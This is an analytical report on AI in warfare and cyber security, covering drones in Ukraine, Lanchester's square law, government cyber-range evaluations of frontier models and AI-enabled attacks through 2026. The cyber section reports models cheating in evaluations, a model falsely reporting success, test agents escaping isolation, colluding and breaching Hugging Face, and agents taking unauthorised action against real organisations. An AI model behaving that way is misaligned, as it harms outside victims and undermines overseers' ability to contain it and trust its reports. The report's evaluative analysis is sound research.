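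Much depends on whether AI improves faster than defenders can adapt. Nets and decoys take less time to deploy than sensors across an ocean, and a defender could see the sensors being installed. But a sudden improvement in software that interprets existing satellite images might leave no visible sign. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could create dangerous periods before defenders adapt. They expect politics and military bureaucracy to slow the attacker even then, although both would also slow the defender.

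Deterrence could also become less safe without any breakthrough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks governments will take with AI in nuclear forces. A government that wrongly believed a rival could find its launchers might drive them faster, build more warheads, or let junior commanders fire without orders from the capital. Each step would make its weapons harder to destroy, and some would make an accidental launch more likely.

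## Drones in Ukraine and after, 2022–2026

Iraq lost the war of 1991 in six weeks without correcting its main mistakes. By the summer of 2026, Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for more than four years, long enough to copy each other's weapons and find ways to stop them. Much of that contest has been over small, cheap drones, which Calcara and colleagues left out of their study of air defence. The war is the most recent one that people cite in arguments about AI, although people have steered most of its drones.

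### Who steers the drone

A person steers a remotely piloted drone by radio or cable, using the pictures it sends back. The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small racing drone of this type that carries explosives and costs a few hundred dollars. Its pilot wears video goggles and flies it into the target. An autonomous drone would search for a target, select it and attack without a person steering. The Shahed, an Iranian long-range drone that Russia also builds, falls between the two. It flies by satellite navigation without a pilot, but only to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

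The difference matters because a radio link can be jammed. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, visited Ukraine in 2024. His talk that September, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, described most of the drones there as remotely piloted and completely dependent on the link to their operators. Scharre (2026) wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in June that most drones were still remotely piloted or used only simple automation. Many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves for the last several hundred metres if jamming cuts the link. Others fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by matching camera images to stored satellite pictures. In both cases a person has already picked the target. The war therefore provides plenty of evidence about cheap, accurate weapons but much less about autonomous ones.

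### How far to trust the figures

Scharre says Ukraine produces four million drones a year. That may be right for 2026, but President Zelensky already claimed a capacity of four million in October 2024, when his government had ordered about 1.5 million for the year. Capacity is easy to confuse with output. The total is also a poor measure of military strength, because it counts a $400 racing drone and a long-range bomber as one drone each.

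Scharre also reports that drones have overtaken artillery and now cause most Russian casualties. Drones probably do cause more casualties than artillery, but their exact share is uncertain, partly because drones film their own hits, unlike shells, and Ukraine rewards units for hits they can prove on video. Ukrainian gunners were also short of shells in early 2024, so drones made strikes that artillery would otherwise have made. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. The estimate relied heavily on Ukrainian units and does not cover casualties. The institute's researchers also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's racing-type drones never reached their targets.

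Interception rates are the least reliable figures. The Ukrainian air force said Russia launched 728 drones on the night before 9 July 2025. It reported shooting down 296 and said another 415 had been jammed or had vanished from radar. The interception rate was 41 per cent counting only the drones shot down, or 98 per cent including those jammed or lost from radar. Some of the missing drones were unarmed decoys, and the air force had good reason not to publicise Russian hits.

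The figures from the 2026 war with Iran are also hard to use. Scharre says Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region in 39 days, and that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones. These counts imply an interception rate of 26 per cent, but they may not cover the same weapons or dates, and defenders often ignore missiles headed for empty desert.

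### Jamming, fibre-optic cable and interceptors

By 2023, both armies were flying small attack drones in large numbers and using jammers to drown out the pilots' radio signals. In May of that year, the Royal United Services Institute estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, mostly to Russian electronic warfare. Pilots switched to frequencies that the jammers did not cover, and the other side then built jammers that did, so a change of frequency often helped for only weeks or a few months.

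Russian units then removed the radio link. In 2024 they began using drones controlled through a hair-thin glass fibre that unreels behind them for ten kilometres or more, and by August the units were flying them regularly in the fighting around Kursk. A jammer cannot affect a signal inside the fibre, and the drone emits no radio waves for a detector to pick up. Ukraine had many of its own by the following spring, so Russia's lead lasted well under a year.

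Guiding a weapon through a trailing cable was an old idea, since the Sagger missile used in 1973 also trailed a wire. Israeli crews could shoot at the Sagger's operator, but a drone pilot can sit in a cellar far out of sight. Soldiers have instead hung nets over supply roads, carried shotguns and hunted for the pilots' hiding places. These measures reduce the damage but have not neutralised the weapon. Its main limits are physical: the reel is heavy, the cable snags, and the drone cannot fly farther than the cable reaches.

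The other answer to jamming is a drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres. A jammer near a vehicle is strongest at close range, where such a drone no longer needs its pilot. This is the war's clearest case of a countermeasure pushing an army towards autonomy, though so far only for the final seconds of a flight.

The Shahed took longer to counter. Russia first used it in September 2022, and Ukraine defended its cities with missiles, jamming and truck-mounted machine guns. These defences became inadequate as Russia increased its launches from hundreds a month to more than 6,000 in July 2025. Ukrainian companies responded with small, fast interceptor drones that pilots fly into Shaheds, and that July Zelensky set a goal of producing 1,000 a day. Russia in turn flew Shaheds higher and fitted some with jet engines.

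| Capability | Counter | Approximate adaptation time |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled attack drones, in large numbers by 2023 | Jammers on vehicles and in trenches | Months |
| Widespread jamming, 2023 | Fibre-optic control, 2024 | About a year |
| Shahed drones, first used in September 2022 | Interceptor drones, in large numbers during 2025 | Nearly three years from first use, but less than a year from the mass launches that began in late 2024 |

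The dates are rough because some units adopted each device long before others. The last row has the same ambiguity as the figures for the Sagger. Neither army gained a decisive advantage from any of these changes. But both were at war, and each army's pilots and engineers exchanged results every week, giving them feedback that a country at peace doesn't have.

### Scharre's argument from Iran

Scharre argues that the United States is losing the technological lead it had in 1991, because cheap drones and AI are available to nearly everyone. His main evidence is the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 and stopped on 8 April. American forces carried out over 13,000 strikes, but Iran still killed seven American service members, destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft and hit several radars. When Scharre wrote, Iran's government was still in power and controlled shipping through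 the Strait of Hormuz.

He emphasises cost. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and a Shahed drone about $35,000, a ratio of 114 to one. Some recent estimates put the Shahed at $7,000, which makes the ratio 571 to one. He calls shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot a Pyrrhic victory, but this ignores the value of whatever the drone was going to hit. The E-3 radar aircraft that Iran destroyed cost $300 million, as much as 75 Patriot interceptors.

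His point about stocks is stronger. The United States used roughly half its Patriot missiles in the war and between 50 and 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude. Replacing them will take years. Cheaper interceptors should help, but how much depends on the price of a Shahed, which outsiders can only estimate. The American Merops interceptor costs around $15,000, less than half the higher estimate for a Shahed but more than twice the lower one.

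The Iranian evidence supports only part of the argument. Scharre himself says that missiles, not cheap drones, destroyed the E-3 and struck five refuelling aircraft. The AI users he describes in that war were American planners, who used language models to rank targets and assemble strikes. The war does show that a much weaker state can hurt American forces at bases far behind the front. The claim that AI will help such states do this is a forecast that depends on how quickly the technology spreads.

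Scharre puts Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, and cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best freely downloadable models trailed by three months. Both gaps are shorter than Dear's estimate. If these estimates are right, no army can count on having better models than its rivals for long. But Scharre goes too far when he says the United States has no discernible advantage in emerging technologies. He also wants it to keep advanced chips from China because a country's computing power will limit how widely it can use AI, and that advice makes sense only if the United States has an advantage in computing power to protect.

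He is more convincing on production. The US Army was buying 50,000 drones, which Ukraine reportedly makes in under five days. The Pentagon's plan to buy 340,000 by 2027 for over $1 billion, or some $3,000 each, would match about a month of Ukrainian output. The obstacles are China's dominance of the market for cheap parts and the Pentagon's habit of buying small numbers of very expensive weapons, not the technology. An earlier American programme aimed to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems and produced hundreds. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) also calls the American gap in military AI institutional rather than technological, and argues that shortages have pushed rivals towards more lethal choices.

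Scharre thinks methods matter more than equipment, and cites Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in technology. Armed services can resist a method for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. The US Navy could have put stealthy combat drones on its aircraft carriers to extend the ships' reach, but it chose tanker drones that refuel crewed fighters. Scharre attributes this choice to a wish to protect pilots' jobs.

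### Would other armies fight like this?

Edward Stringer, a retired RAF air marshal, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in February 2026 that he was staggered to hear officers still say "we wouldn't fight like the Ukrainians". He thought the remark complacent and rather arrogant. He said future wars would involve much of what is happening in Ukraine, though they would not look exactly the same.

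The officers' argument has some merit. Neither Russia nor Ukraine gained control of the air, so the front settled into trenches within easy reach of small drones. A NATO force would first try to destroy the enemy's air defences and then bomb the drone factories, depots and pilots behind the front, though it might not succeed against Russia. Stringer's counter-example was Israel's twelve-day air campaign against Iran in 2025. It combined ordinary combat aircraft with drones, cyber operations and intelligence work, so even an air force that can fight as it prefers may need the tools Ukraine uses.

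American officers have dismissed the lessons of a foreign war before. Scharre recounts that in 1943 General Lesley McNair, who commanded the US Army's ground forces, called Germany's armoured advance through France an aberration and argued that tanks should support infantry.

Sir Hew Strachan agreed with Stringer about complacency. He said Britain would try to avoid a long war of attrition but might not be able to. He complained that attention to drones had crowded out larger matters. Ukraine still lacks an effective system of conscription, though it had eight years to create one between Russia's first attack in 2014 and the full invasion. As a result, it is short of soldiers at the front and puts people with scarce skills, such as computer specialists, in the infantry. Briefings on the Russian economy had forecast a crisis for 2025, then 2026 and then 2027. Ukraine's allies had sent supplies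 a little at a time, enough to keep it fighting but not to give it superiority.

The two men's positions are compatible, and Strachan's helps to explain the use of drones. An army short of infantry and shells has good reason to use machines that kill at a distance, so some of the apparent technological revolution may be a response to shortage. Drones also need pilots, factories and money. Stringer told the committee that, according to open sources, China was covertly funding about 60 per cent of the Russian effort and had built railway lines to drone factories in Russia. Both claims are hard to check, but if they are roughly right, Russia's drone fleet depends on the kind of industrial support Strachan wanted the committee to discuss.

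Stringer wanted an independent commission, modelled on the Committee of Imperial Defence, to study the war in Ukraine, because Ministry of Defence officials were picking the lessons that suited their favourite programmes. The proposal is reasonable, though the same committee accepted the greatly inflated bombing forecasts of 1937.

Dear went furthest, telling the committee that buying a crewed or partly crewed system for 2030 would be a fairly large bet against AI progress. He relied on the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. He put it at about an hour in 2025, doubling every four months, and expected it to reach a full working year by 2029. The arithmetic is correct, since eleven doublings take 44 months and turn one hour into 2,048, roughly the hours in a working year. At the earlier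 rate of one doubling every seven months, though, the time horizon would reach only about 78 hours, or two working weeks, in the same period. The forecast also has little direct bearing on drones, because a system that can do a year's worth of software work may still fail to tell a tank from a decoy through smoke when it runs on the small computer that a cheap drone can carry.

### Lanchester's law and the cheaper air force

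In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) look beyond Ukraine at four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They conclude that American forces may have to change how they operate to benefit from AI, making more use of large numbers and deception.

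Their case for numbers uses a model that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published during the First World War. Suppose A aircraft of quality a fight B aircraft of quality b, where quality means how fast each one destroys opponents. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² and bB² fall at the same rate, 2abAB, so the difference between them never changes. The side with the larger value wins, and the difference determines how many of its aircraft survive. A force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers, so a force outnumbered two to one needs four times its opponent's quality to be equally strong.

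ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes RAND's example, in which 300 superb autonomous fighters meet 950 cheap ones. If the better aircraft have a quality of 9 and the cheap ones a quality of 1, the strengths are:

9 × 300² = 810,000 and 1 × 950² = 902,500

The larger force wins. The difference is 92,500, whose square root is about 304, so about 304 of its 950 aircraft survive and all 300 of the better aircraft are lost. Because it is outnumbered, the better force starts by inflicting fewer than three losses for each of its own, rather than the nine it would inflict if numbers were equal.

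ScienceBlog writes that the swarm wins every time. It does in the equations, because they leave out chance, but the margin is thin. With a quality advantage of nine to one, 900 cheap aircraft would only draw. Small changes to the example reverse the result:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The 950 win, with about 304 left |
| The better aircraft have a quality of 11 | The 300 win, with about 89 left |
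| Jamming or a software fault disables 60 cheap aircraft before the fight | The 300 win, with about 45 left |
| The cheap aircraft arrive in two equal waves | The 300 win, with about 200 left |
| The aircraft can fight only one against one | The 300 win, with about 194 left |

The law assumes that all the aircraft arrive together, that each can find and shoot at any opponent, and that survivors switch at once to a new target. It also assumes that none retreat or run out of missiles. If aircraft must search for each other or fight one on one, extra numbers lose much of their effect, because the aircraft not yet fighting contribute nothing. Strength is then closer to quality multiplied by numbers, which gives 2,700 for the better force and 950 for the cheaper one.

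The same choice of law determines whether cheap aircraft are good value. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. For equal money, one side could field 4.7 times as many aircraft, which would multiply its fighting strength by 22 under the square law but only by 4.7 under the simpler rule. If each crewed aircraft were nine times as good as a robotic one, the crewed side would therefore win only under the simpler rule. Autonomous aircraft would also save money in other ways, since they need no pilot training and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

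The authors take their nine-to-one ratio from a comparison of the Me 262, the German jet of 1944–45, with the American P-51D Mustang. They suggest that this is about the largest advantage one side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. One aircraft is weak evidence for such a limit. Germany was also short of fuel and trained pilots, and American fighters caught many of the jets during takeoff or landing. The American units at 73 Easting did far better than nine to one, though their opponent was hardly sophisticated.

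Ukraine does not test RAND's example directly. A force of 950 remotely piloted fighters would need 950 pilots and as many working links, so the savings depend on an autonomy that most drones in Ukraine lack. An attack drone that explodes on impact also differs from a fighter that survives to shoot again, because its success depends on how many drones the defender can stop at once. If a base can stop 50, an attack by 40 would achieve nothing, while 30 of 80 would get through. Numbers count heavily in both cases, and The Strategist's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* ranks them first in air campaigns, ahead of persistence and technical quality.

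### Decoys and orders

RAND researchers doubt that AI will make the battlefield transparent. They imagine software that coordinates decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage, so that the enemy's sensors report too many possible targets. According to ScienceBlog, they add that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", a mathematical term for problems that no known method can solve quickly in every case. This is weaker support than it sounds, because planning the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies find good enough routes every day. Their simpler argument, that no system, however capable, can analyse information it does not have, is better.

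Forces trying to find the enemy have done well so far near the front in Ukraine. Scharre reports that constant drone surveillance has made it hard for either side to gather forces for an attack, and he recommends that American troops spread out and invest in camouflage and decoys. Dispersed units are harder to command from a distant headquarters. RAND researchers expect armies to keep letting senior commanders set the aim while local commanders decide how to achieve it, because each knows things the other does not. Scharre expects commanders eventually to direct swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones that coordinate among themselves. Commanders would then have to decide in advance what the drones may do when the link fails. Beyond drone warfare, the RAND researchers think cyber defenders may gain from AI that writes safer code.

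## AI systems and computer defences, 2025–2026

Computer security gives more direct evidence than the war in Ukraine of how well defences work against AI that acts by itself. During 2025 and 2026, AI models broke into simulated networks in government tests and into some real networks, while defenders used similar models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

### The cyber time horizon

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests leading AI models, often before release. It gives each model small, self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. A model's cyber time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from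 September 2025, at 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The slower rate multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the faster rate by 5.9. Two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

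AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks were too short to show where it would start to fail. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but the resulting scores understate what an attacker with more money could do. Cheating may inflate the scores, since AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

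The overall trend still looks fairly solid. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from tests of general software work by the research organisation METR. But a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and doubling it need not double the number of successful attacks. Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on how well the network is maintained and how watchful its security team is.

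### Simulated networks

A real attack combines many such tasks, so AISI also builds cyber ranges (simulated company networks). One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

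In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would give the newer version a lead at least this large nearly one time in five if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. AISI gave the models network access at the start and did not penalise them for setting off alarms, and nobody was defending the networks. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

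AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, helped review the design. Zero Energy has much stronger protection, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took control of the research part of the network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

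| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. That is probably the time for its fastest run.

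The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and the network had automatic protection software but no security team. AISI had to switch off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The test was harder in other ways, because Zero Energy had none of the old equipment, forgotten accounts and busy employees that most companies have. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

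AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for the models' abilities, since more money, better software around the model or a skilled human partner could improve the results. But real attacks could succeed less often than the results suggest, because a security team might stop even a model that solved Zero Energy every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, which would give a competent team a good chance to notice it, but GPT-6.2 Astra could do much of its work overnight.

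### Tests with some defence

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, it scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the older model. If the evasion tasks resemble real monitoring, the ability that matters most against a security team hardly improved between the two models.

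Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although the same model later solved AISI's hardened network every time. Both results could be right, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and AISI's models had started further inside the network than intended. Such findings depend heavily on the target the testers build.

*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that models at the time were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied greatly from run to run, and they left warning signs when the target had defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) also used AI models as defenders and gave them 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. In at least one setup, the defenders kept the attacker from reaching any of its targets. That is encouraging, but real defenders seldom know when an attack will start, and both papers predate the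 Astra models. None of these tests shows how an Astra model would perform against a working security team.

### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services and so has a commercial interest in the threat, calls this the first large espionage campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI". Anthropic said the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work but sometimes falsely reported success. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to check its account.

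Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days while it closed accounts and warned victims. It told the public roughly two months after the first signs. It could detect the campaign because the attackers used a model running on its own service. If they had downloaded an openly released model and run it on their own computers, no AI company would have been monitoring their use.

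In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

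| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports | 46 |

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Five days from attack to disclosure is quick by the usual standards of computer security. But the agents needed at most three days to carry out the attack, so the defenders' speed helped other organisations more than Hugging Face. AISI later had a similar failure, when AI agents in one of its cyber tests took prolonged, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Isolated test environments are themselves a defence, and in both cases they failed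 to contain the agents.

Criminals and state-backed hackers now use AI attack programs that automate much of an intrusion. A developer released one of these, ARTEX, in July 2026, supposedly for authorised security testing. According to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, the FBI issued an alert on 13 November saying attackers had used it since at least August. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Another attack, on a backup service, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customers. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies still circulate.

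CISA, the American agency that protects civilian government networks, has responded to "numerous" incidents involving such programs at federal, state and local bodies and at critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Greig also lists other recent breaches at American government departments but does not attribute them to AI. It is easy to blame AI before there is evidence. Tech outages in November prompted talk of AI finding flaws in old software, and the British work and pensions ministry took services offline after a cyberattack on 28 November. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports both incidents but gives no evidence that AI caused either.

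### Restricted release

An AI company can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before attackers can. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too powerful for general release. The company instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said it had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of its lead over competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about a later Anthropic delay, points out that outsiders cannot check a company's account of when it would otherwise have gone ahead.

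OpenAI gave defenders much less time with GPT-6 Astra, relying on safeguards rather than a long delay. On 3 September 2026 it released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Before the release, OpenAI said that early tests could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. At that level a model can, for example, carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

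In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 per cent succeeded. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI monitors users and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, so this assumption is unrealistic, and monitoring matters about as much as the refusal rate.

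Neither approach helps once an openly released model is good enough. AISI found in mid-2026 that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects openly available models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX already rely mostly on Chinese models. Restricted release therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year, which is useful only if they fix many flaws in that time.

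### Finding flaws and installing fixes

AI can already find and repair some flaws quickly. DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. On average, a fix took about 45 minutes and each task cost about $152. These systems are now more than a year old, and today's models are much better.

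Defenders have also used AI on their own systems. AISI had leading models search its research platform for configuration mistakes. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic addressed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, though the article does not specify whether AI found them or how serious they were. Many repairs may mean that the software is becoming safer, or only that it had many flaws to begin with.

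A fix protects an organisation only after someone has installed it. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2025 examined flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as devices that let employees connect from home. Organisations completely fixed only about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year, and the median time to do so was 32 days. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours. Many have good reasons for taking longer. A hospital, for example, must test a fix before installing it on machines that keep patients alive, and some old equipment has no fixes.

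Faster discovery of software flaws can make an organisation easier to attack for a while, even if it installs fixes as quickly as before. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. The number of published flaws that an organisation has yet to fix is roughly the number of new fixes per day multiplied by the average number of days it takes to install one. If it receives ten important fixes a month and takes a month on average to install each one, it will have about ten unfixed flaws at any time. If AI raises the number of fixes to 50 a month, it will have about 50, unless it installs them faster. To keep the number at ten, it would have to cut the average installation time to about six days.

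Speed also matters once an attack has begun. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline may take an hour. If the attacker needs only minutes, the organisation could lose its data in that time. He recommends removing every program, account and connection that people do not need. This should work against both human and AI attackers, and it does not require defenders to act faster than the attacker.

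Current attack programs are fast but noisy, so the Irish cyber security centre recommends setting traps for them, such as fake systems that no honest user would touch. The advice is sound for now, but an attacker could presumably tell a program to work more slowly and quietly, and Irregular's evasion scores are high enough that defenders should not count on attacks staying noisy.

### Why AI may eventually favour defence

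Heitzenrater and colleagues at RAND expect AI to favour cyber defence in the long run, largely because it can help people write safer code. A developer can use AI to search a program for flaws before selling it. If attackers later search the same program with the same model, the developer will already have repaired most of the flaws they could find. One repair can also protect every customer, while an attacker has to break into each customer's systems separately. Attackers would then have to spend much more on each new flaw.

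The argument depends on developers searching thoroughly. AISI found that models can solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so an attacker who uses more than the developer did could find flaws the developer missed. Each new model may also find more flaws, so developers need to repeat the search whenever a better model appears, preferably before attackers get it. The main argument for restricted release is that it gives developers this head start. Developers also have to trust the code that AI writes. Veracode, a company that sells code-checking tools, reported in 2025 that models introduced a security flaw in 45 per cent of its coding tasks. Newer models may introduce fewer, but code written in 2025 will be in use for years.

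The transition is dangerous mainly because safer new software does not protect old software. Power stations, hospitals and government offices run programs that nobody has searched for flaws with AI and whose makers may no longer exist. Attackers can search those programs now. New defences also take time to build. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that an AI-powered national defence system planned by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, may take five years. At AISI's February rate, the time horizon of the best models would double nearly 13 times in that period, though the rate may not hold for that long.

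Encryption could be a further problem. After recent advances in cryptography, three American security bodies and eight technology companies issued statements, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*. The companies and the US government urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. It is not yet clear how serious these advances are or what part AI played in them. Trust in a modern cipher, like Germany's confidence in Enigma, depends on nobody having found a shortcut to breaking it, and replacing a widely used cipher takes years.

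### Were the defences outpaced?

Serious cyber incidents in Britain seem to have fallen in the year to August 2026, while the best models' cyber time horizon grew several times over. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises the NCSC's report for that year. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks. It gave support in 337 cases, down from 429 a year earlier, and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, down from 204. A change in how the centre classifies incidents could explain some of the fall, and the reporting year ended in the same month that the FBI first saw attackers using ARTEX. Even so, the figures are evidence against the claim that AI had overwhelmed British defences by the summer of 2026.

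Attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that AI attack programs exploit the same vulnerabilities with the same techniques as before, but faster and on a larger scale. This suggests organisations that install fixes promptly and protect their accounts can still stop most attacks. However, CISA describes attackers' programs as they were in late 2026, and AISI saw the Astra models devise techniques that no model had shown in its earlier ranges.

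The fastest attacks now known have outpaced organisations that take a month to install a fix or an hour to disconnect a system. These organisations had poor defences before AI, but human attackers were scarce and often ignored them. AI attackers are inexpensive enough to target them too. The test environments at OpenAI and AISI also failed, which is more worrying because specialists built them to contain AI. Well-run organisations seem to have held up so far, though victims often don't disclose attacks and nobody has a reliable count of the attacks that failed.

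The newest models have not yet had a proper public test against a skilled security team with its own AI tools, the defence that matters most against a determined attacker. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh warns against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Openly released models are perhaps half a year behind, so anyone may be able to download a model capable of this by the spring or summer of 2027.

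## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

Openly released AI models trail the best private ones in hacking ability by only about half a year. Armed forces have long had trouble keeping a lead that rivals can see and copy. The British battleship HMS Dreadnought is probably the best-known example. As the leading naval power, Britain had the most to lose from the ship.

### HMS Dreadnought

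Around 1900 a typical battleship had four 12-inch guns and various smaller ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016). Gunners corrected their aim by watching for splashes around the target, and splashes from small shells made it harder to tell where the large ones had landed. In 1904, Japanese and American designers therefore began to consider ships with only heavy guns. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* reports that Japan started building one in 1905 but ran short of 12-inch barrels and used mostly 10-inch guns.

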